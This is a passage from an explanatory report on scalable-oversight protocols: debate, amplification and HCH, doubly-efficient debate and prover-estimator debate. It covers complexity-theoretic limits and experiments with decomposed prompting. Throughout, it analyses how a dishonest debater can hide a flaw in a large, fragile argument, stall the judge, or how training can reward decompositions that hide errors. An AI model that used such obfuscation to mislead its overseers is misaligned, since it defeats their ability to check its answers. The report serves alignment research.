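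Limits on the debaters' computation undermine this hope. Suppose Bob can perform only a polynomial number of steps. If Alice's tree has no more leaves than that, he can check them all and point to any false one. But if it has exponentially many leaves and only one is false, he will almost certainly find no flaw, just as he would if the argument were sound. The judge then can't infer from Bob's silence that the argument is sound, and a judge who rewards Alice for it will reward false answers too. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA".

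A reader proposed that both debaters write out detailed arguments at the start and then quote from each other's during the debate. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But writing out an argument takes time in proportion to its length, so the method covers only arguments short enough to write out in full, which limits it to the complexity class MA.

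Suppose that every claim splits in two. Debaters with unlimited computation could settle a question with about 10<sup>30</sup> leaves in a hundred rounds. If the debaters must be able to check every leaf and can perform only a trillion steps, they can cover about 40 levels. Each further level doubles the computation they need, whereas for unlimited debaters it would only add one round.

The loss can be serious in shallow trees too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyzes a two-level debate. Suppose a model solves a problem in a million steps, and a person would need a million smaller steps to follow any one of them. The full argument then has a trillion steps. In the debate, Alice writes out her million steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, for a total of two million. If neither debater knows which of the million steps is wrong, Bob has to check them all, which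 takes the full trillion steps.

The class names should not be taken too literally. In Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a training method "accesses" a class if a person who knew the model was playing optimally could trust its answer to any problem in that class. A commenter objected that if real machines can't solve problems outside polynomial time, they can't play these optimal strategies, so a safety argument that relies on optimal play doesn't apply to the systems people will build. Another commenter answered that results about ideal play are still useful, much as a proof that a learning algorithm would succeed with infinite data gives some confidence in it.

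The second commenter also pointed out that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve small examples of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although the method is easy. So MA is a poor guide to which particular answers a model can defend. The link between the length of the argument and the computation available in training still holds despite this objection. Barnes and Christiano admit that complaining about MA may seem "rather academic", but they think the same limit caused serious problems in their debates between people.

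### What the limit leaves out

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by generalizing from data. The limit affects both. Some conclusions follow from a chain of reasoning that is clear at every step but too long to write out. Others rest on learned concepts, like the physics experts' instincts.

A model's learned concepts cause trouble only when they don't help it find flaws in an argument the judge can read. A model might immediately recognize that a bridge design is unsafe but be unable to find the error in a thousand-step calculation that says it is safe. If the model's concepts match the steps of the calculation, it can point to the wrong step. Even then, it may fail to convince the judge that it would have noticed any flaw in its own argument.

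A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* named translation as one of the worst cases, if a model has learned a language only from text in that language. There may be no manageable argument for why the model's translation of a sentence is correct. But the commenter added that a false translation might be hard to defend for long without contradictions. Even when nobody can lay out a piece of knowledge in steps, it may be connected to so many other things that lying about it is difficult.

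### When the argument goes through

Barnes and Christiano credit Geoffrey Irving and others with noticing years earlier that good play might take too much computation. Hidden flaws lower the ceiling only if a correct answer depends on an argument that is both large and fragile, the debaters cannot find flaws in such arguments, and the honest debater cannot show the judge that a flaw would have been found if one existed.

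An earlier model of debate independently supports the view that size and fragility matter. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a list of features. On each turn a debater truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge updates correctly. Each debater has *N* turns. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the worst-case error is as large as possible. Here too, the limit depends on whether one debater could present the entire case alone.

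The hard questions in this setting are fragile ones, where a single feature can change the answer. If the question is whether all of *K* features are present, the honest debater must reveal every feature, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If the question is whether an odd number are present, the judge may stay at 50% confidence until the last feature is revealed.

Kovařík and Carey also analyze stalling. They construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At first the two cancel out, and the judge ignores both. When the dishonest debater reveals that the problem exists, the judge's confidence in the true answer falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a stronger version, one objection takes *k* turns to answer, and the dishonest debater keeps stalling until the judge runs out of patience. The honest debater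 knows every answer and lacks only time, so a longer debate would help. In the factoring argument, more turns would help Bob only if he had enough to search for the factor.

On other questions, a debate can come close to the truth even if most of the evidence is never stated. Kovařík and Carey consider cases in which each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. After each debater has taken 100 turns, the error is at most about a thousandth of the largest possible difference between answers, although most of the features may still be unknown. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments too large and too fragile for such a partial debate to work.

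The second condition, that debaters can't find the flaw, is sensitive to small amounts of skill. In the ten-level logic tree, Bob's chance of success is one in 1,024 if he is right half the time at each split, about one in 35 if he is right 70% of the time, and better than one in three at 90%. Alice therefore has to keep finding subclaims about which Bob can only guess. This is easier in training than it sounds, because the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, and a statement that puzzles one will probably puzzle the other.

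Obfuscating an argument may still be hard in most subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested looking for the circumstances that make obfuscation possible, since a mistake has to be spread thinly over many leaves of the argument tree. Another researcher replied that on most tasks, more work gradually produces better answers. Developers could then give one debater more computing power, switch the advantage to the other, and see whether the verdict switches too. Factoring is unusual because there is almost no partial progress between knowing no factor and knowing one, so a little extra effort brings Bob no closer to an answer.

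The third condition fails if Bob can show that Alice is bluffing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test using questions with a planted answer, or trapdoor. Bob secretly chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice claims she can answer such questions but gets this one wrong, the judge has reason to doubt her claims about the original intervals.

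The test requires Bob to plant answers in questions that look just like the real ones, which he can't always do. In some puzzles, the task is to find an input that produces a given output from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly. Bob can create a solved example by picking an input and publishing its hash if he is free to choose the output. If the output is fixed in advance, finding even one solved example may be too hard for him.

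Alice can also say that she doesn't know. When a reader raised this objection, the respondent conceded that her ignorance would count against her only if the judge had reason to think the planted question was as hard as the real one. For products of primes, Bob can give that reason by following the same recipe that produced *x*. The researchers did not know how to state a useful version of that similarity for questions in general.

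## Amplification: when the subquestions are harder than the question

In the factoring debate, Bob can at least tell the judge that Alice is wrong. In amplification, a person and several copies of a model work on a question together without an opponent, so nobody objects to an error that none of them can see.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues trained a model, X, with four processes that run at the same time:

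1. A person, H, answers questions by putting a fixed number of subquestions to X, and the system saves each exchange.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these exchanges to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers a large number of new questions.
4. X learns to give the answers from process 3 directly, without any subquestions.

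H′ is meant to save human labor. H only has to demonstrate how to divide questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than demonstrating how to solve whole tasks. But H′ needs constant retraining because X's replies change as X improves.

Each round adds one layer of decomposition. X trains only on the question and the final answer, not the steps between them, so it may learn a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues wanted to allow this because solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

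One of the five test tasks used a permutation of 64 items, a rule that moves each item to one of 64 positions and never moves two items to the same position. The question was where an item ends up after a given number of moves, up to 63. To find its position after 12 moves, H asks where it is after six, and then where an item starting from there would be after six more. A model trained directly on the correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question. But the program that stood in for H already had a good method for each task, so the experiments didn't test what happens when H divides a question badly.

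Even with good decompositions, H′ and X together were slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because each answer depended on several correct replies. If H′ needs two replies and each is right 99% of the time, about 2% of its answers will be wrong. If errors kept compounding this way for six levels, nearly half the answers would be wrong, though nothing that severe happened in these experiments.

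### Humans consulting HCH

This loop approaches an ideal called HCH. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano imagines a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. A comment under the post describes how to train a version of this in stages. A model first learns to predict Hugh's answers, and each later stage learns from the one before. Reaching the ideal would take infinitely many rounds of training.

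Whether such a tree could answer hard questions depends on factored cognition, the idea that sophisticated reasoning can be broken into many small and mostly independent tasks. Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that for much of what a model knows, there is an argument, possibly enormous, in which a person could understand every step. They consider this roughly equivalent to saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer.

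### A decomposition into questions the model cannot answer

When a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked how obfuscated arguments would affect amplification, Barnes replied that the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the entire tree, an overseer can't always tell a bad decomposition that gave a wrong answer from a good one that gave the right answer. Barnes planned a longer post on the subject, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

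The factoring problem from the debate shows how this could happen. Let *x* again be the product of two secret primes, so that the model can tell that *x* is not prime but can't find its factors. Under amplification, H might divide the question of whether *x* is prime like this:

1. H splits the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 intervals, each about equally likely to contain it.
2. H asks 1,000 copies of the model whether *x* has a factor in their interval.
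3. None of the copies can factor *x*, so each one replies "probably not".
4. H combines the replies and concludes that *x* has no factors and must be prime.

Of the 1,000 replies, 999 are correct, but the conclusion is wrong. Process 4 then trains the model on that conclusion, which teaches it to give a wrong answer to a question it could previously answer correctly.

If *x* were prime, H would see the same 1,000 replies and reach the same conclusion, this time correctly. To tell the two cases apart, H would have to keep dividing the intervals until a person could check each one, which means expanding the whole tree.

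H could have asked better questions that the model can answer, such as what result a primality test gives for *x* and why the test is reliable. But H has to know in advance which questions the model can answer, and a question about one interval looks easier than the original question about all of them.

Asking for probabilities helps only if H combines them correctly. Suppose each copy knows that *x* is composite and gives its interval a 0.1% chance of containing the smaller factor. That factor must be in exactly one interval, so the chances add to 100%, and H correctly concludes that *x* is not prime. If H mistakenly treats the intervals as independent, H calculates only a 63% chance that there is a factor from the same replies.

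### Errors without an opponent

A dishonest debater looks for subclaims that the opponent can't settle, but in amplification an honest person can choose such questions by accident. Someone who has never heard of primality tests might well check whether a number is prime by looking for factors one interval at a time.

If X only imitates the answers it sees, it gains nothing by misleading H. But Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, developers would turn the judgments of H and X into a reward and train X to maximize it. X could then earn a higher reward with a confident guess that made the final answer look better. They also suggested that a very capable X might take over choosing the subquestions. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) similarly argues that because human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, developers should train a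 stronger AI to divide a task into parts a human-level AI can judge. If the reward depends on how plausible the result looks, training could favor decompositions that hide errors, even though no model is trained to win an argument.

Barnes told Filan that if training produces arguments that are persuasive but wrong, debate will have this problem, while amplification only might. But debate also has an advantage, because when Bob knows that a conclusion is false, he says so, and the judge at least learns of the dispute, whereas H hears no objection in the factoring example.

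Copies could also answer "I don't know." In the toy experiments, H returned a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, in a task that asked for the shortest route between two points in a network, H did this if X named a first stop that wasn't connected to the starting point. The replies in the factoring example are all consistent, so a check like this would miss the error. If the copies had answered "I don't know," H would have had no answer, and the method would have failed at completeness instead of soundness. The model's correct answer would still have gone unrewarded.

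### Whether the ceiling is the same

Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments a possible "quantitative limitation" for both debate and amplification. HCH would answer the factoring question correctly, because it could assign a separate copy of Hugh to every possible factor. No real model can learn to reproduce the work of so many copies. Amplification therefore falls short of its theoretical reach for the same reason debate does, which is that a model with limited computation has to fill in the tree.

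Even so, amplification may be more limited than debate. A debater who already has an answer can choose the best way to support it, while H in amplification has to find a useful decomposition before anyone knows the answer. Most people who can check one line of a proof could not have found the proof, so debate might handle a question that H never finds the right way to decompose. H could ask a strong model to suggest a decomposition, but would then have to trust the suggestion.

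### The case for and against factored cognition

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the case for decomposition with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H could ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. Other copies could break usefulness down by route and passenger group, and H would decide how much each consideration matters. The method doesn't have to be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have the conflicting interests that hinder human organizations, which often outperform individuals anyway.

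Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, analyzed a model that can call fresh copies of itself, each of which works on one subtask and returns only its answer. They proved that every computable problem can be broken down this way. They also proved that copies that can each view only *S* words or symbols at once can together carry out computations whose length grows exponentially with *S*. However, the calls may be nested exponentially deep, and the copies may repeat a lot of work.

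This result is less encouraging for amplification than it sounds. The proof simulates a computer, with each copy keeping track of one moment in the computation and one place in memory. A copy has to call other copies to work out what was in that place at that moment. The theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists, but amplification also needs a model that can learn to answer the subquestions without expanding the tree every time.

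The main argument against factored cognition is that people find good questions by learning from the answers to earlier ones. Someone who works alone on a hard problem for years can do this many times, but a person in an HCH tree may have only an hour, and so can change direction only a few times. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. Twenty excellent answers that add 20% each would multiply it by about 38. A lone thinker who gains 0.1% per question but asks 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000.

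H could ask the copies what to ask next, but to get a good answer, H would have to write down everything H has learned so far. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise warns that decomposition can fail when subtasks lose context or are too vague, and says it "remains open" which tasks can usefully be divided.

The idea is hard to test with people. Barnes told Filan that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people, because each person has to work without knowing the full context. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

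### Language models that divide their own work

Experiments with language models are easier to run and can compare decomposition with direct answers from the same model. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions that take several steps. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its subquestions asked for the founding members, their capitals, and then the northernmost of those cities. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, so a model that answered all the subquestions correctly would also get the final answer right.

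The models answered in three ways: directly, with all the subquestions in view, or one subquestion at a time without seeing the original question. The last method is the most like amplification. These results, in percent correct, are typical of the contrast between weaker and stronger models:

| Model and question set | Direct | All subquestions in view | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, Bamboogle | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
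| Llama 70B, FRAMES | 26.6 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES | 71.7 | 72.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

The three strongest models, all from 2025, did worse when they answered the subquestions one at a time in 16 of the 18 comparisons. They must have answered some whole questions correctly while getting at least one of the subquestions wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never lost more than about three points when they could see all the subquestions, so missing context probably explains much of the loss. The losses are modest, and the questions mostly test memory, so the results are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

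Decomposition helps much more when a task is too long or complicated to handle at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave models a programming environment in which they could search a long text with code and call other models on parts of it. On a task that required comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with up to three. The environment therefore accounts for much of the gain.

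Their test on long reasoning problems is more relevant to Barnes's concern. The method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, these two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, both higher than without the method. The model could evidently answer the right subquestions, but it didn't reliably find them without help.

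Other studies found gains when models received suitable subquestions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on two-step questions in several languages, giving a model subquestions worked better than asking it to reason step by step, possibly because the model's own explanations did not follow the steps the task required. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when subquestions were always present in training, the model came to depend on them, explored less and stopped improving.

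More levels of calls can make things worse. Qwen3-Coder, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, scored 48.0 with one level on a task that required labeling and counting many entries, but 26.0 with two. It often made coding mistakes, and extra levels spread them to more calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other models. On the same kind of task, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 when it answered directly to 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but it scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the improvement is little evidence of better reasoning. Wang used only 20 questions per condition and ran each condition once.

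One of Wang's failures is an example of lost context. The task was to find certain "magic numbers" hidden in a long text. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek instead correctly listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which are 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126.

All these experiments had known correct answers, while amplification is meant for questions that nobody can check. Madhwal and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answer, in which the model responds "I don't know" whenever its direct and decomposed answers disagree. This method caught wrong answers better than standard measures of uncertainty. It would also catch the factoring error, since the model's direct answer is that *x* is composite. But amplification trains the model to repeat the decomposed answer, so the disagreement should fade during training. Developers would need to save the model's direct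 answers before training changed them.

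## Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole argument out

A flaw can stay hidden in a recursive debate because nobody writes out the whole argument tree. Barnes had already agreed with a reader that debaters could avoid this problem by writing out their full arguments at the start. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024, first released in 2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned this idea into exact rules and proved how much work those rules require of each participant.

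### One transcript and one disputed step

The debate starts from a plan, a set of instructions in ordinary language that would settle the question if someone followed it. In the researchers' example, the question is whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of opinion, so the plan requires many human judgements as well as routine steps.

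1. Alice carries out the whole plan and writes down every step. Where the plan calls for a human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

Bob can carry out the plan himself, so he doesn't have to guess which step to name. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the lines before it, and he will find it by going through her transcript once. If she made no mistakes, the judge will approve any step he names.

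These rules defeat the factoring argument. To show that *x* is prime by searching intervals, Alice would have to write out a test of every possible factor, which would take more than 10<sup>616</sup> lines. If the plan is to use Fermat's test instead, the transcript contains about 2,000 squarings of 617-digit numbers and the arithmetic behind them. Alice can reach the answer "prime" only by getting a line wrong, and Bob can quickly find that line by computer.

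### The theorem

To prove results about such debates, theorists treat the judge as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers single questions and cannot be inspected. Complexity theorists have methods for a single untrusted system to prove the result of a long computation to a much weaker checker, but the main theorems behind these methods fail when the computation can consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use two competing debaters, which makes efficient checking possible again.

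A debate is doubly efficient if it requires little work from both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must need only polynomial time. The judge must do much less work, and the number of human judgements should ideally stay constant. The definition does not limit the dishonest debater's computing power.

Their theorem covers any question that a plan can settle in *T* steps, if people always give the same answer to the same question. There is then a debate in which the honest debater always wins, at these costs:

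| Participant | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | O(*T* log *T*) time |
| Judge | O(*l* log *T*) time |
| Human judgements | O(1) |

- *T* is the number of steps needed to follow the plan without having to convince anyone. Each human judgement counts as one step.
- *l* is the length of a question put to the human.
- O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of".
- log *T* is roughly the number of binary digits needed to give a position in the transcript, or about 20 for a million steps. It appears because a step can refer to earlier lines, and the debater has to keep track of where they are.
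- O(1) is a number that stays the same however large *T* becomes. Here it is at most one.

A million-step plan therefore costs each debater some multiple of 20 million elementary operations, and it costs people one judgement.

The theorem relies on cross-examination. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, the debaters and the judge may question separate copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. The judge may also read only selected parts of the transcript. To implement cross-examination with language models, developers can run several copies or delete the earlier messages from a model's context.

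Without cross-examination, Alice describes the complete state of the work halfway through the plan, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The judge still needs only a constant number of human judgements but must read every state that Alice described. This takes O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the amount of memory the plan uses, so the judge has a lot to read if the plan keeps a thousand studies in memory.

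In another version, Alice also has to devise the plan. She writes a proposed solution and a justification for it, and the debate is about whether every line of the justification is correct. The theorem for this version assumes that an honest Alice already has the solution, so it does not account for the work of finding it.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the model to judgements that vary, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. At each step, Alice must now state the probability that this person would answer "yes". For example, she might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study.

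The transcript still needs one definite answer at each step, and Alice cannot be allowed to choose it. If she could pick an answer that only 25% of people would give, and did so at ten steps in a row, she would have followed a path with a probability of about one in a million while reporting every percentage honestly. The debaters therefore draw the answer by lot:

1. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
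2. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random if either debater chose randomly.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the transcript records a "yes". Otherwise it records a "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that her probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her figure. If he never stops it, the last line of the transcript decides the debate.

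Bob cannot detect very small errors in these probabilities, and over a long plan they might add up and change the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if the chance of a "yes" changes by at most δ for every question the plan could ask people, the chance that the whole plan ends in "yes" must change by less than *K* times δ. A plan with a small *K* tolerates small errors.

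Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways to summarize a yes-or-no survey, by the share of people who said "yes" and by whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and each has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share changes by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. They argue that it is hardly meaningful to compute such a fragile result from human judgements.

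Fragility also increases the honest debater's time to O(*K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*) and the number of human judgements the judge needs to O(*K*<sup>2</sup>). In the worst case, *K* is proportional to *T*. For a million-step plan, a *K* of only 1,000 makes *K*<sup>2</sup> equal to a million, so the debate saves no human judgements compared with asking people about every step.

Even when *K* is small, the constant number of answers the judge needs can be large. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge collects 192*d*<sup>2</sup> ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where *d* is 150*K*. With *K* equal to 1, that is about 20 million answers. Much of this comes from wide safety margins in the proof, and a practical version could use far fewer. But the theorem guarantees only that the number will not grow with the length of the plan, so it could still be more than a developer can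 afford.

The honest debater wins at least 60% of these debates. Running the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to roughly 99%. Training may not need the repetition, because honesty is already the better strategy on average if it wins 60% of the time. The researchers formalized this theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

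### What the protocol recovers

In the factoring debate, Bob lost because he had limited computing power. Under the new rules, an honest debater with limited computing power beats a liar with unlimited power. Extra computation doesn't help the liar, because a transcript that follows the plan correctly cannot end in the wrong answer.

The protocol also saves a lot of human effort. If a developer would otherwise have to pay people to check a million steps, the version with fixed judgements gets the same verdict from one check. But the protocol covers only arguments that the debaters can write out. These are the arguments in MA, which Barnes and Christiano already thought debate could handle, so the protocol doesn't extend what debate can supervise.

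Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities. If the transcript depends on a thousand judgements that neither debater can predict, Bob must again guess which one is wrong.

Accurate predictions cause a different problem when people are consistently mistaken, because the protocol rewards the answer people would reach by following the whole plan themselves, errors included. If people are reliably wrong about one step in 10,000, a million-step transcript contains about 100 places where Alice has to repeat their mistake or risk losing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 conference slides list this kind of bias as future work. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that even a correct verdict does not determine everything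 else a debater's statements convey.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to relying on two debaters, because developers may not be able to ensure that the debaters are equally capable and that one is truthful. They show that a single system can sometimes prove its answer to the judge. One of their methods works when the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The judge then needs to check only about 1/ε judgements (around a hundred if ε is 1%), up to a constant factor.

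This method doesn't work for arguments that a single wrong judgement can overturn, because the judge might have to check every judgement to find the wrong one. Debate with fixed judgements can handle these arguments because Bob does that checking. An opponent is therefore most useful for these arguments, provided they are short enough to write out.

### The cost of the full transcript

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later used the pull request from the start of this report to explain what the protocol gives up. In the recursive debate, Alice only had to defend one function, then one library call, then one version number. In a doubly-efficient debate, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" in their paper on prover-estimator debate.

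The theorem measures the debaters' work against *T*, the number of steps in the version that people can check. But a model may reach the answer in far fewer steps, *t*, by a method that people cannot check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has learned a shortcut from its training data. The shortcut may take very few steps, while a justification that people can follow might be about as long as the training data.

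A theorist could reply that the difference can't be too large. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any realistic computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so *T* should be no more than some fixed power of *t*. This rules out an exponential gap, but a polynomial one can still be far too large. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps and can write 100 human-checkable steps per second:

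| Length of the full argument | Number of steps | Time to write it out |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| *t*<sup>2</sup> | 1 million | about 3 hours |
| *t*<sup>3</sup> | 1 billion | about 4 months |
| *t*<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 300,000 years |

Every row counts as efficient under the theorem, because each length is a fixed power of *t*. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an exponent of 100, which here would mean 10<sup>300</sup> steps. A developer might accept three hours of computation for an important question, especially if it saved months of expert time, but few could accept four months of computation for every question in a training run.

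Doubly-efficient debate also requires extra computation after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect developers to keep running the debate whenever someone uses the model, without human judges, and to trust Alice's answer if Bob finds no flaw. Both debaters therefore have to work through the full argument each time, whereas in the original proposal a user could take the model's opening answer.

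The protocol therefore gives up completeness on questions whose full arguments are too long to write out. An honest Alice who knows the answer to such a question gets no reward for it, while an unconstrained system can just give the answer. This is at least the safer way to fail, because a dishonest Alice has to write out a full argument too. The loss is small if people can check most of what a model knows in about as many steps as the model used, but large if the model relies on learned shortcuts that take people millions of steps to justify.

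Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether another protocol could keep the honest debater's work manageable without requiring a complete transcript. Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as correct only for "certain limited classes of problems" and say that later protocols extend debate to more classes.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used cross-examination to work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit of *m* logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, and then its two inputs and its output. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

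The same method can shorten the judge's work in other debates. After the debaters argue in the usual way, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one of them. For every problem in PSPACE, the class that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle, the judge reads only O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the question.

The judge can't read much less than this. Each bit can affect which bit the judge reads next, but a judge who reads *k* bits can choose from fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> positions. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, *k* must therefore be at least about log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this bound by at most about three bits.

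Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits to settle a question a million bits long, however complex the problem is. That is optimistic, because O(log *n*) allows for a constant multiple. If working out the verdict takes a circuit with *n*<sup>2</sup> gates, their method needs about 43 bits, which is still very little to read. However, a bit in this model is only a value in a circuit, and the researchers have not yet worked out how the amount of reading changes when the judge has to consult human values.

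The PSPACE result doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers list debaters with limited power as an open problem. Each extra bit in an address doubles the number of positions Bob can point to, but it can also double the number he has to search. With 60 bits, he can point to any of about 10<sup>18</sup> steps. If he can only check them one by one, at a billion per second, checking them all takes about 36 years.

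In the factoring debate, 2,048 bits, or about two sentences of text, are enough to identify the false line in Alice's argument. The judge could easily read that much, but Bob can't work out which line is false.

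## Prover-estimator debate: putting probabilities on subclaims

Bob's task in recursive debate, finding the flaw in Alice's argument, is too hard, and doubly-efficient debate makes it easier only by having Alice write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later kept the short, narrowing debate by changing Bob's task. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the flaw, and Alice gains only if she can show where his probabilities are wrong.

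Code reviewers work a little like this. They can often tell where bugs are likely, even though it is hard to find a specific bug by reading the code. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) imagine a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. A reviewer in a recursive debate would have to name a bug. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can doubt the function without naming one, and the programmer then has to produce evidence, such as tests, that the doubt is excessive.

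### A debate from start to finish

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate with *d* levels runs as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into *q* subclaims. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for working out the claim from its subclaims, such as "all must be true" or "a majority must be true".
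4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
5. A computer draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
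7. After *d* levels, a person judges the one remaining subclaim. This judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The check in step 5 prevents Bob from calling Alice's answer worthless and then agreeing with everything she says to support it.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of 4 and three levels, they are:

| Stage | What Bob's probability has to match | Stake |
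|---|---|---|
| Opening | Alice's answer | 1/256 |
| Round 1 | his own estimates for the subclaims | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | his own estimates one level down | 1/16 |
| Round 3 | his own estimates at the lowest level | 1/4 |
| Last round | a human judgement | 1 |

In the opening round, Alice receives on average the stake times the probability Bob assigns to her answer. In the other rounds, she gains or loses the stake times the size of the mismatch.

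### What a hidden flaw earns

Suppose again that *x* is the product of two secret primes and Alice says that *x* is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her answer a probability of 0%. He knows that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, but not which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true.

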